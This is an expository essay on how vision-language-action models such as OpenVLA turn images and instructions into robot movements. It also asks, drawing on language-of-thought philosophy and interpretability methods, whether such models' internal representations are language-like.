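# Language-like internal representations in robots controlled by large sequence models

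## How a sequence model controls a robot

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", into robot movements. Engineers start with a network trained to continue text, extend it to images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The network internally represents what it has computed about the scene as long lists of numbers. Researchers study whether it arranges the numbers that stand for a cup, a drawer or a half-closed gripper in the way it arranges words, or whether training on movements has produced some other arrangement.

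### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model is a sequence model, which means it takes a series of units called tokens and estimates which token comes next. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all its tokens. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Llama 2 first replaces each token with a list of numbers called the token's embedding, which it looks up in a table. In the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), each embedding contains 4,096 numbers. Each embedding corresponds to a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to be close together.

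The embeddings then go through a stack of 32 layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well token *i* matches token *j* with the product *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the shorter lists. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the values to the list for token *i*. This is how the list for "cup" in "pick up the red cup" can come to include information about the colour. Llama 2 runs 32 such comparisons in parallel in every layer, and each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

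The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 4,096 numbers to 11,008 units, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096. Each unit thus adds its own fixed direction to the token's list of numbers, in proportion to how active the unit is.

A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it after a given layer. Each layer adds to this list rather than replacing it, so hidden states from different layers share one space and researchers can compare them. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the 32,000 products into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can also run the same multiplication on a hidden state from a middle layer, or on one that represents a patch of a photograph, and see which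 words score highest.

### From language model to robot model

A vision-language model, or VLM, adds two parts before the language model. A visual encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, a small trained network, then converts each list to the length of a word embedding. The language model, now the backbone of a larger system, processes these converted patches the same way it processes words. Developers train the whole system on pictures paired with text, still to predict the next piece of text. This design does not determine how closely the converted patches match particular words.

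Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the paper on a model from the company Physical Intelligence, set out the general recipe for the next step, from VLM to VLA. A recording consists of observations *o* (camera images and the robot's joint positions) and actions *a* (commands to the joints or the gripper), with an instruction *ℓ* attached. Training adjusts the network so as to raise

log π(*a* from time *t* to *t*+*H* | *o*, *ℓ*),

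the log-probability that the model π assigns to the next stretch of *H* recorded actions. This is imitation: the network learns to make probable what the robot in the recording did. The backbones are small by the standards of chatbots. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which presents an open-source robot and model, puts most of them between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

OpenVLA, an open model from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, has one of the larger backbones. Its developers started from Prismatic-7B, a VLM that joins Llama 2 to a 600-million-parameter visual encoder, and trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes (*OpenVLA*, 2024). They made 27 passes through the recordings, whereas language models usually see their data once or twice. They counted errors only on the action tokens, so this training did not reward the network for predicting words correctly.

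The developers tried other VLMs first, and the choice mattered most when the robot had to find the object named in the instruction among several. On five such tasks, the robot model based on LLaVA succeeded more often than the one based on IDEFICS-1, by an average of 35 percentage points. With only one object on the table, the two did about equally well. Using Prismatic instead of LLaVA added roughly ten points on both kinds of task, which the developers credited to its better spatial features. So something from the VLM's earlier training carries over to the robot, but we can't tell from success rates alone whether it is knowledge of words, better vision or some link between the two.

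### One control step in OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a good worked example because its weights, code and training data are public, and because many later models build on it (*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

At each control step, OpenVLA takes one colour picture from a camera that views the robot from outside, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Two encoders process it in parallel: SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Each divides the picture into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 pixels square. For every patch, SigLIP produces 1,152 numbers and DINOv2 produces 1,024. OpenVLA joins the two lists, and a projector of two or three layers (descriptions differ) turns the 2,176 numbers into 4,096. The instruction adds perhaps 20 tokens of ordinary text. The picture and the instruction are the model's only input. *What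 Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) states that the model gets a single image per step and no history, and the original version gets no readings from the robot's joints either.

The image patches come before the instruction in the sequence. Each token can only use information from itself and earlier tokens, so the patches' hidden states cannot depend on the instruction. For example, the hidden states of the patches showing the pot are the same whether the robot is told to fill it or move it. Only the instruction tokens and later tokens can combine information from the image and the instruction.

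The 280 or so tokens pass through 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token, for a total of about 37 million numbers of hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to score every vocabulary entry, and picks the entry with the highest score. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process until it has seven new tokens: three to move the gripper along three axes, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. Code converts each token into a number, the arm moves, and the camera supplies the next picture. The model runs about six of these cycles a second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

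The conversion between numbers and tokens is simple arithmetic. For each of the seven dimensions, the developers took the range between the 1st and the 99th percentile of the training data and cut it into 256 equal bins. Suppose that for forward movement the range runs from −32 to +32 millimetres. Each bin is then 64 / 256 = 0.25 mm wide. A recorded movement of +10.1 mm lies 42.1 mm above the bottom of the range, and 42.1 / 0.25 = 168.4, so it falls in bin 168, counting from zero. Going the other way, the robot receives the middle of that bin:

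−32 + 168.5 × 0.25 = 10.125 mm.

The error here is 0.025 mm, and for values within the range it can never exceed half a bin, or 0.125 mm. A recorded jerk of 50 mm is outside the range, so it is assigned to the last bin and decoded as 31.875 mm. The extremes are cut off deliberately, to keep a few outliers from widening all the bins. This could happen in RT-2, the Google model from which OpenVLA takes the scheme, because its range ran from the smallest value to the largest.

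Each bin needs a token, but Llama 2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) reserves only 100 places for new ones. The developers therefore overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary. An entry that once stood for a rare character now stands for bin 168 in all seven dimensions, so it means a forward shift in the first position and a rotation in the fourth. The training objective also treats the bins as unordered symbols. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct bin, and it is the same whether the remaining probability went to a neighbouring bin or a distant one. If the network represents bins 168 and 169 as neighbours, it learned this from the data.

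### Four ways of producing movement

Coded action tokens of this kind are the oldest of four output formats in use, and the computation they require adds up quickly. A robot with two arms and 14 joints that takes 50 commands a second would need 700 tokens a second. Most of these would be almost identical to the previous token for the same joint, so the network would learn little from them.

FAST, which Physical Intelligence introduced in January 2025, reduces that redundancy by compressing a whole stretch of movement into tokens at once. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the path of each joint as a sum of waves. Smooth movements need only a few slow waves, so most of their coefficients round to zero. Byte-pair encoding, which also builds the vocabularies of language models, then merges frequent runs of numbers into single tokens. The company reports that general-purpose robot models train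 five times faster this way. As in OpenVLA, the output consists of tokens from a vocabulary that also contains words.

In direct regression, the model outputs movement values as numbers instead of tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA in which a four-layer network replaces the layer that scored the vocabulary and computes the movement values directly from the last hidden states. The variant also produces several time steps in one pass, whereas the original needed seven passes for one step. Without the scoring layer, the model cannot output words, and training no longer pushes its last hidden states to align with the vectors of vocabulary entries.

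The fourth format adds a separate action expert, a smaller network beside the backbone that uses the backbone's hidden states through attention. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) and π0.5 (2025) both have one. The expert usually works by flow matching. In training, the developers blend a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε* to get *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* is between zero and one, and the expert learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the directions it predicts. This works well when there are several good movements. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a regression that minimises average error may steer it down the middle, into the obstacle, whereas flow matching produces a path on one side or the other, depending on the noise.

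Regression and the action expert output movements without words, while the two token formats keep the vocabulary but give some of its entries a new meaning. This distinction is less clear inside the network. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues train the backbone to predict FAST tokens. They give the action expert access to all of the backbone's hidden states but block the expert's training signal from flowing back. The expert therefore generates smooth movements from hidden states shaped by token prediction. A backbone with an action expert can also still write text. In π0.5, it names the next subtask in words before the expert moves the arm.

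### From Gato to the models of late 2026

Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters that produced image captions, chat replies, button presses for video games and the movements of a block-stacking arm, all as sequences of tokens. It learned text and control together from scratch. Google's PaLM-E, in March 2023, started from an already trained language model and took images and robot readings as input alongside words, but it output a text plan, which a separate controller carried out. For RT-2, in July 2023, Google trained large vision-language models to output the movements themselves. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls this the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model that handled many tasks without special training for each. A year later, OpenVLA beat a 55-billion-parameter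 successor of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks, with a seventh of the parameters.

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. As of late October, it was the newest model the company had named, although *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers customers access to the company's unnamed "latest models". π0.7 has a backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. Besides an instruction, it accepts pictures from a separate image generator that show what the scene should look like a moment later. The reason Ai and colleagues give is that some details that decide success are hard to put into language. For example, the instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

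Google splits the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that moves the robot and a VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans, talks to people and tracks progress. An improved VLA followed on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) says the new VLA and the planning model together sorted car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though Google did not disclose the number of trials. Google gives the VLA only to partners, so most outside researchers cannot access its hidden states.

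NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced a day earlier, is a world action model rather than a VLA, meaning that one network predicts both the coming camera images and the robot's movements. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists its training data as about 403,000 hours of first-person video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate across 50 tasks of 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. *FLUX 3 Action* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) presents another world action model, with 7 billion parameters and a backbone trained mostly on video, along with images and audio. Because the backbones of these models learned mainly to predict images, findings about VLAs may not apply to them, and there is less reason to expect language-like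 structure inside them.

General-purpose language models have begun to control robots directly. 易 cites a score of 74.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120, a test of robot control, but the model took 18.56 seconds to make each decision. OpenVLA takes about a sixth of a second, and a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth.

### LIBERO, the common test bench

Much of the research on VLAs uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Bo Liu, Yifeng Zhu and colleagues released in 2023. In these tasks, a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper handles household objects. Each task comes with a one-sentence instruction and 50 human demonstrations, and a program checks whether the goal state holds at the end. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and report its success rate on each of four suites of ten tasks.

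In the Spatial suite, the robot always puts a black bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as between the plate and a small dish or on top of a cabinet. In the Object suite, the robot always puts an object into a basket, and the tasks differ in which object it is. The Goal suite keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what the robot should do with them, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. The Long suite, also known as LIBERO-10, combines steps, such as turning on the stove and then putting a coffee pot on it.

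The suites differ in how much a model needs the instruction to succeed. In Goal, all ten tasks begin from practically the same picture, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In the other three, the starting scene is often enough to identify the task, so a network could do well with little use of the words. High scores, such as the average of about 97% that OpenVLA-OFT achieved over the four suites in 2025, are therefore weak evidence that a model understands its instructions.

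### Words in, movements out

Llama 2 was trained on about two trillion tokens of text before it saw any robot data. Its 4,096-dimensional space formed as it learned to predict words, and robot training adjusts that existing space. The space remains useful because instructions still arrive in words. To pick up an eggplant, the robot has to connect the word "eggplant" with certain patches of the image, which the vision-language model had already learned to do.

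But training on robots rewards only correct movements, which depend on distances, angles and when the gripper closes. These can take exact values that have no name in English, such as a shift of 10.125 mm. The network might keep its word-like structure for recognising objects but not for computing movements. It might also keep the structure throughout even though it no longer affects anything, or gradually lose it until the instruction serves only as a label for a memorised trajectory. A robot that puts the eggplant into the pot could be doing so in any of these ways, and watching it may not show which.

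## What it means for an internal state to be language-like

In OpenVLA, the hidden state for an image patch is a list of 4,096 numbers. Researchers who call such a state language-like may mean that it is close to the vectors of words that describe the patch, that it preserves the similarities between things that a language model has learned, or that it has parts that combine the way words do. Word vectors in a language model tend to have all three properties, so researchers who find one in a robot model can easily assume the others. But a robot model's states could have any one of these properties without the others, or have all three without the model using them to move the arm.

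### Closeness to words, similarity and structure

Word alignment is the simplest to check. A hidden state is word-aligned if it lies close to the model's vectors for words that fit, such as "cup" for an image patch that shows a cup. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity. They multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products and divide the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

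A robot model shares geometry with a language model if pairs of items with similar internal states in one also tend to have similar states in the other. To test this, a researcher computes the similarity of every pair of items in each model and checks whether the two sets of similarities are correlated. The models need not have the same axes or number of dimensions. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) uses this approach to compare the representations of an agent that learned by acting with those of language and vision-language models. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that large networks converge on a similar geometry whatever data they learn from.

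A robot model can share a language model's geometry without word alignment. Suppose a toy language model represents "cup" as (1, 0) and "mug" as (0.8, 0.6), so the pair has a cosine of 0.8. If a robot model's states for the same objects are rotated 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), they also have a cosine of 0.8. But the robot model's state for the cup has a cosine of 0 with the word "cup" and 0.6 with "mug", so a search for the closest word returns "mug".

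Conversely, each object's state can be closest to the correct word even though the similarities between states mainly reflect location. Suppose each state is the sum of the object's word vector, which has length 1, and a vector for its place on the table, which has length 3 and is at right angles to every word vector. Suppose also that the word vector for "cup" has a cosine of 0.8 with "mug" and 0.1 with "plate". The cup's state then has a cosine of 0.32 with "cup" and 0.25 with "mug", so the closest word is correct. If the mug is at the far end of the table, with the opposite place vector, and the plate is beside the cup, with nearly the same one, the cup's state has a cosine of about 0.91 with the plate's state and −0.82 with the mug's.

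Combinatorial structure requires separate, recombinable parts for objects, properties and relations, and an order or set of roles that affects the meaning. A warehouse program could have this without either of the other two. It might store "17 ON 4" for a cup on a plate and "4 ON 17" for a plate on a cup. The number 17 doesn't resemble any word, and the program treats it as no more similar to 18, the code for a mug, than to any other code.

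### Causal use

A network may encode a fact that has no effect on its output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, distinguish two conditions that most naturalistic theories of representation share. Under the information condition, an internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents. Under the use condition, that information must guide later processing in an appropriate way.

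Grammar can illustrate the difference between information that a language model's hidden states contain and information that the model uses. To test whether the hidden states represent the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, a researcher trains a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the subject's number from those states. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the states contain that information. The researcher then erases only the number information from the states. If the model starts to produce verbs that disagree with their subjects, it was using that information.

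Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, passes both tests. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers edited those activations to flip a square, its next move became one that would be legal on the altered board. Later work found that the network seems to compute the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules, so causal use of a representation doesn't guarantee that the network has a single coherent model of the world.

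Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, holds that geometric relations between internal states represent relations between things only if some operation uses them. Attention can use them because it computes products between the vectors of different tokens. A robot may also use a state that isn't language-like, such as a hidden state that encodes an exact distance and drives the arm directly without resembling any word.

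### The language of thought

The idea that thinking has the structure of a language is much older than neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* credits the first systematic treatment to William of Ockham, around 1323, and the modern revival to Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). The hypothesis holds that people think in a mental language, "Mentalese", whose symbols combine into sentences. The meaning of each sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The hypothesis concerns this combinatorial structure and does not claim that Mentalese sounds like English or that its symbols align with English words.

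Fodor's argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can always extend a thought. Someone who can think about John's daughter can think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on without an obvious limit. A finite mind could do this with a finite stock of symbols and rules that apply repeatedly. Critics answer that nobody has had an infinite number of thoughts, so the argument explains an idealised ability that no one has observed.

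The argument from systematicity avoids that problem. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if the thought consists of separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, because the thinker can rearrange the same symbols to form the other thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) turned this into a challenge to connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They held that systematicity is a psychological law and that only symbols with combinatorial structure can explain it. On their view, a neural network can explain the law only by implementing such symbols, which makes it merely one way to build a classical symbol-using machine, much as a chip is one way to run a program. They allowed that someone could build a systematic network, but objected that someone could just as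 easily build one that represents "John loves Mary" and cannot represent "Mary loves John".

Half of this argument does not apply to robot models, because nobody supposes there is a law that VLAs are systematic, which would need explaining. The argument still suggests a useful test of whether a model that can represent the bowl on the plate can also represent the plate on the bowl.

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) explains that behaviour alone can't show whether a model's internal representations are systematic. It uses levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley set out in 1994. A system with weak systematicity handles new combinations of familiar words, but only if each word appears in a position it occupied in training. A system with strong systematicity also handles words in positions they never occupied in training.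 For example, in LIBERO's Spatial suite the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, so a command to put the plate on the bowl would give both objects roles they never had in that suite. However, the backbone was pretrained on text that mentions plates in every grammatical position, so even this test is less strict than it looks.

A network can also succeed by using shortcuts. SCAN, a benchmark with 20,910 artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", requires a network to translate each command into a sequence of actions. Vegner and colleagues cite a finding that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations. Failure is ambiguous too, because one part of a system may represent things systematically while a later part loses the structure before it reaches the output. This could easily happen in a VLA that passes hidden states from a language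 backbone to a separate action expert.

### Six properties, and what pictures and maps lack

Many kinds of representation have structure, so structure alone can't make a format language-like. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum propose six properties that are more specific. These are easier to grasp when contrasted with pictures and maps, the best-known rival formats.

| Property | In a language-like format | In a picture or map |
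|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves the other parts intact | The same area shows both the pink and the square |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" | Moving the marker for a tree also changes what the marker represents |
| Predicate-argument structure | "Mary is tall" applies a predicate to a person, and is true or false | A picture is more or less accurate, but perhaps never true or false |
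| Logical operators | "Not", "or" and "if" attach to any sentence | An empty park can suggest "no rabbit", but the negation of a map is not a map |
| Inferential promiscuity | "A or B" and "not A" lead automatically to "B" | Other operations are natural, such as rotating an object |
| Abstract content | One symbol can stand for bottles in general | A drawn bottle has some particular shape |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the six properties as partly independent scales and don't require all of them. They predict that the properties tend to occur together, so finding one raises the odds of finding the others. Much of their evidence comes from vision, infants and animals, where ordinary language is unlikely to explain the results. They also accept that a mind may contain several formats, including images and networks. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in an entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive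 Science, add that different systems in one mind may use different languages of thought. They leave open whether the motor system could use the representations of higher cognition.

Other philosophers find the case much weaker. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) concludes that the evidence supports only something close to inner speech, the experience of talking silently to oneself. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, object to describing internal representations as sentences, pictures or maps at all. They argue that people made these tools for communicating, and that there is no reason to expect a brain or a network to use the same formats. Some theories of vision, for instance, posit a mental pointer, like the phrase "this one", to explain how people keep track of a moving object. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani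 describe a simpler account, in which the visual system tracks the object as long as some of its properties, such as its path or colour, carry over from one moment to the next.

That warning matters for robots because a VLA's hidden states might not resemble a sentence, a picture or a map. A researcher who tests only for these familiar formats could misdescribe them.

### Binding objects to roles

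The rival format that matters most here is the distributed vector, in which many numbers jointly represent each thing. The difficulty for vectors is to record who does what to whom, or which object is on the left. Suppose a model uses three numbers per word:

- red (1, 0, 1)
- cup (2, 1, 0)
- left of (0, 1, 1)
- blue (0, 2, 1)
- bowl (1, 1, 2)

The simplest way to represent "red cup left of blue bowl" is to add all five vectors, which gives (4, 5, 5). But "blue bowl left of red cup" and "blue cup left of red bowl" contain the same words, so they give the same sum. A probe could detect a cup, a bowl, two colours and a spatial relation in this vector, but a robot couldn't use the vector to pick the object on the left.

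Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* gave a general solution in 1990. It represents each object, called the "filler", and its role as vectors, and combines them by taking their tensor product. The tensor product of a filler *f* and a role *r* is a grid of numbers whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *f*ᵢ × *r*ⱼ. Adding the grids for all the objects gives one representation of the scene.

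Let the role "on the left" be (0.6, 0.8) and "on the right" (0.8, −0.6). These two vectors now carry the relation, so the vector for "left of" is no longer necessary. The red cup is red plus cup, or (3, 1, 1), and the blue bowl is (1, 3, 3). With the cup on the left, the top row of the grid is

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.6, 1.8).

The other rows follow in the same way, and the two scenes now differ:

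| Scene | Sum of the words | Objects bound to roles, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup left of blue bowl | (4, 5, 5) | (2.6, 1.8), (3.0, −1.0), (3.0, −1.0) |
| Blue bowl left of red cup | (4, 5, 5) | (3.0, −1.0), (2.6, 1.8), (2.6, 1.8) |

A network recovers the object on the left by multiplying each row, entry by entry, by the role vector for "on the left" and adding up each row's products. In the first scene, the top row gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3, and the other two rows give 1 each. The result is (3, 1, 1), the vector for the red cup. In the second scene, the same operation gives (1, 3, 3), the vector for the blue bowl.

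The recovery is this clean because the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Penn, in *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of lecture slides on Smolensky's paper, notes that linearly independent vectors also work, with a different learning rule. But binding a filler of 4,096 numbers to a role of the same length would take a grid of almost 17 million numbers.

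Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on what counts as a part. The numbers 3, 1, 1 do not appear as a unit in the first scene's grid, although one multiplication recovers them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that a genuine constituent must be present whenever the whole is present, as the word "cup" is present in the sentence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise hold that tensor products do not preserve the identity of the original elements, and so lack role-filler independence. David Chalmers and others replied that a network can operate on such hidden structure directly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure, so the two camps could not be disagreeing about whether structure was needed. Murat Aydede concluded that if the operations respond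 to the structure, the network may count as having a language of thought after all, in an unfamiliar physical form.

In explaining a robot's behavior, the operations a model can perform on an internal state seem more important than whether the state is called language-like. If later layers can extract the object on the left, and the arm's movement depends on the result, the model has the kind of structure an instruction needs. A transformer also has an option that needs fewer resources than a full tensor product, because it keeps separate hidden states for separate tokens. Millière and Buckner describe language models that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together by adding an abstract "binding ID" vector to both.

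### Do language models have such structure?

The recent philosophical debate has mostly been about models that process text. Klein's sceptical paper *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) defines a format by the operations it allows and by what stays the same under them. A set has no order, a list has one order, and a graph can have richer relations among its elements. Klein takes human language to need something richer than a list, and argues that the transformer architecture supports lists at best. The argument is about the format of the running hidden states, which Klein separates from their content. Hidden states might carry information about grammatical structure without having that structure themselves.

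This distinction is useful for interpreting probe results even if the larger argument fails. A probe that reads "cup left of bowl" from a hidden state reveals the state's content but not its format. Klein's case covers only very simple language models, and Klein archived the paper as a draft that was not entirely satisfactory, while standing by the general argument. Many robot instructions may not need anything richer than a list. To place one object to the left of another, a model has to keep the two objects' roles distinct, which an ordered list can do.

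In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. An associative system might go from "cup" to "saucer" because the two often occur together, whereas a system with a language of thought can also draw a conclusion because of the logical form of its premises.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) offers evidence on the other side from four experiments in which language models learned logical concepts, combined them into rules and revised the rules as new examples came in. They matched how people learned such rules more closely than symbolic models with built-in logic did. The paper concludes that if a language of thought requires logical concepts, some language models meet that requirement. The condition matters because the results mainly concern logical operators and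 come from the models' outputs.

Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do almost perfectly on synthetic tests that put known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely on tests that require new structures. Some of those failures came from quirks in the benchmark's answer format, and performance improved significantly once researchers removed those quirks. Transformers trained on small symbolic programs have also developed circuits that track any variable through a chain of assignments. These circuits show that the architecture can learn structure-sensitive operations, but not that a large model trained on web text and then on robot recordings has learned them.

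Mallory's position fits this evidence better than either side's does. A transformer may contain several formats at once: arbitrary labels, directions that stand for features, and distances that mirror relations in the world. OpenVLA's action tokens are arbitrary labels, but the hidden states that produce them need not be.

A system's internal states could have the right structure without representing anything. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines whether a match between internal relations and relations in the world could give a text-only model's states real content. A robot is connected to the world more directly, through its cameras and its actions on objects, but Millière and Buckner caution that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such content. On the account they describe, whether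 a state represents something depends on whether training selected it for that role.

### What would count as evidence in a robot

The best evidence for word alignment would be if replacing the cup with a bowl, with nothing else changed, switched the word closest to those patches from "cup" to "bowl". Evidence against it would be if the closest words were unrelated to the object, or were the same for almost every patch.

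Testing for shared geometry requires a stricter comparison, because cups and mugs look alike as well as having similar meanings. If the robot model's similarities match a language model's no better than DINOv2's do, appearance is enough to explain the match, since DINOv2 is the encoder in OpenVLA that learned from pictures alone. Movements offer a harder test. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that developers of VLAs do not explicitly design action representations to fit linguistic distinctions, and instead assume that predicting movements accurately will preserve them. Shared geometry for actions would mean that the states group movements by more than path, so that two pushes along different paths lie closer together than a push and a lift along similar paths.

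To test for combinatorial structure, a researcher could train a probe to find the object on the left using only scenes with cups and bowls, then apply it to scenes with plates and bottles. Success would suggest that the model represents the role "object on the left" separately from the object that fills it. If every pair of objects needed its own probe, or the model confused scenes that differ only in which object fills which role, a simple sum of words would describe the state better. To test for causal use, the researcher could replace the state for "cup" with the one for "bowl" and observe whether the arm goes to the bowl, with a random change of equal size as a control. If the arm moves exactly as before, the state probably played no part in controlling it, although the network might hold the same information elsewhere.

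The hardest case is a model that stores "go to this point on the table" when an observer would interpret its state as "pick up the cup". In a review of Fodor's book, Daniel Dennett described a similar case, in which the designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the rival program's moves, but that program contained no explicit rule to that effect. Fodor answered that a system must explicitly represent only what it consults. The program consulted positions on the board, and its tendency to bring the queen out early resulted from how it processed them.

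Suppose the cup stood in the same place in every training recording. A probe for "the target is the cup" would succeed even if the hidden state encoded only the place. Changing that state would also redirect the arm, so the model would appear to pass the test of causal use as well. Philosophers discuss the same problem using a frog whose brain state responds to flies and sometimes to bees, which makes it unclear whether the state represents flies or flies-or-bees. A common solution is to ask what the state was selected to do in the past. This doesn't settle the question for the robot, because "cup" and "this place" led to equally good predictions in every recording.

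An experimenter can test whether a robot's model represents "pick up the cup" or only a movement to a fixed position by moving the cup and leaving a bowl in its old place. If the arm goes to the old position and closes on the bowl, "pick up the cup" was only the observer's description. If the arm follows the cup, the model does more than replay a position, but the arm might still be reaching for the nearest graspable object. Adding a second object and changing only the noun in the instruction would test that.

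Even a robot that passes must convert "cup" into coordinates somewhere, because motors can't act on a noun. The robot can therefore have word-like states earlier on even if a state near the output encodes only a position, as long as the earlier states determine that position. Philosophers of action discuss a similar conversion in people. Shepherd (2017) says that an intention commits a person to a plan, while lower-level motor representations specify the details of the movement. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argued in 2014 that the two kinds of representation should not be able to interact directly. Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, replies that recent experiments contradict several of their assumptions. In a VLA, researchers can record the states before and after the conversion and change them one at a time.

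## How camera images and other sensor readings enter the language model's space

Camera brightness values and joint angles have no entries in a language model's vocabulary, so a VLA has to turn both into vectors of the same length as a word embedding. In vision-language models, most image-patch vectors lie close to those of related words when researchers take the word vectors from words in the context of a sentence. Nobody appears to have run that comparison on a robot model, and there is hardly any evidence about joint angles, touch or force.

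### From a picture to a joined sequence

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the steps that most VLMs use as formulas. The visual encoder's output is a list of vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, one for each patch, and the projector converts each of them:

*p*ᵢ = proj(*v*ᵢ).

The simplest projector is linear and computes *p*ᵢ = *Wv*ᵢ + *b*, where *W* is a grid of trained weights and *b* is a trained list of numbers. With OpenVLA's sizes, *W* would have 4,096 rows and 2,176 columns, or about 8.9 million weights. Most projectors stack two or three such steps with a simple non-linear function in between, so they can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it. The projector applies the same weights to each patch separately. A patch vector can still contain information about the patch's surroundings, because the encoder's attention layers have already mixed information between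 patches.

The model then places the image vectors and the embeddings *e* of the text tokens in one sequence:

*x* = [*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ].

A second camera makes the sequence longer. *ActPrune* (2026) describes robot models with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Their input contains 2*n* image vectors, *n* from each camera. With 256 patches per picture, that would be 512 vectors.

To train the projector, developers show the system pictures with captions and minimise

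−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, picture),

where *y*ₜ is the caption token at position *t*. In the simplest setup they adjust only the projector's weights. Nothing in this objective compares an image vector with the vector for a word. If the vector for a patch of a cup ends up near "cup", this is a by-product of learning to produce captions.

### Why a linear map can be enough

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) trained a visual encoder to work with a language model whose weights stayed fixed, placing image vectors next to text vectors in the model's prompt. The model could then answer questions about the pictures. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze the encoder too and trained a single linear layer to connect it to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

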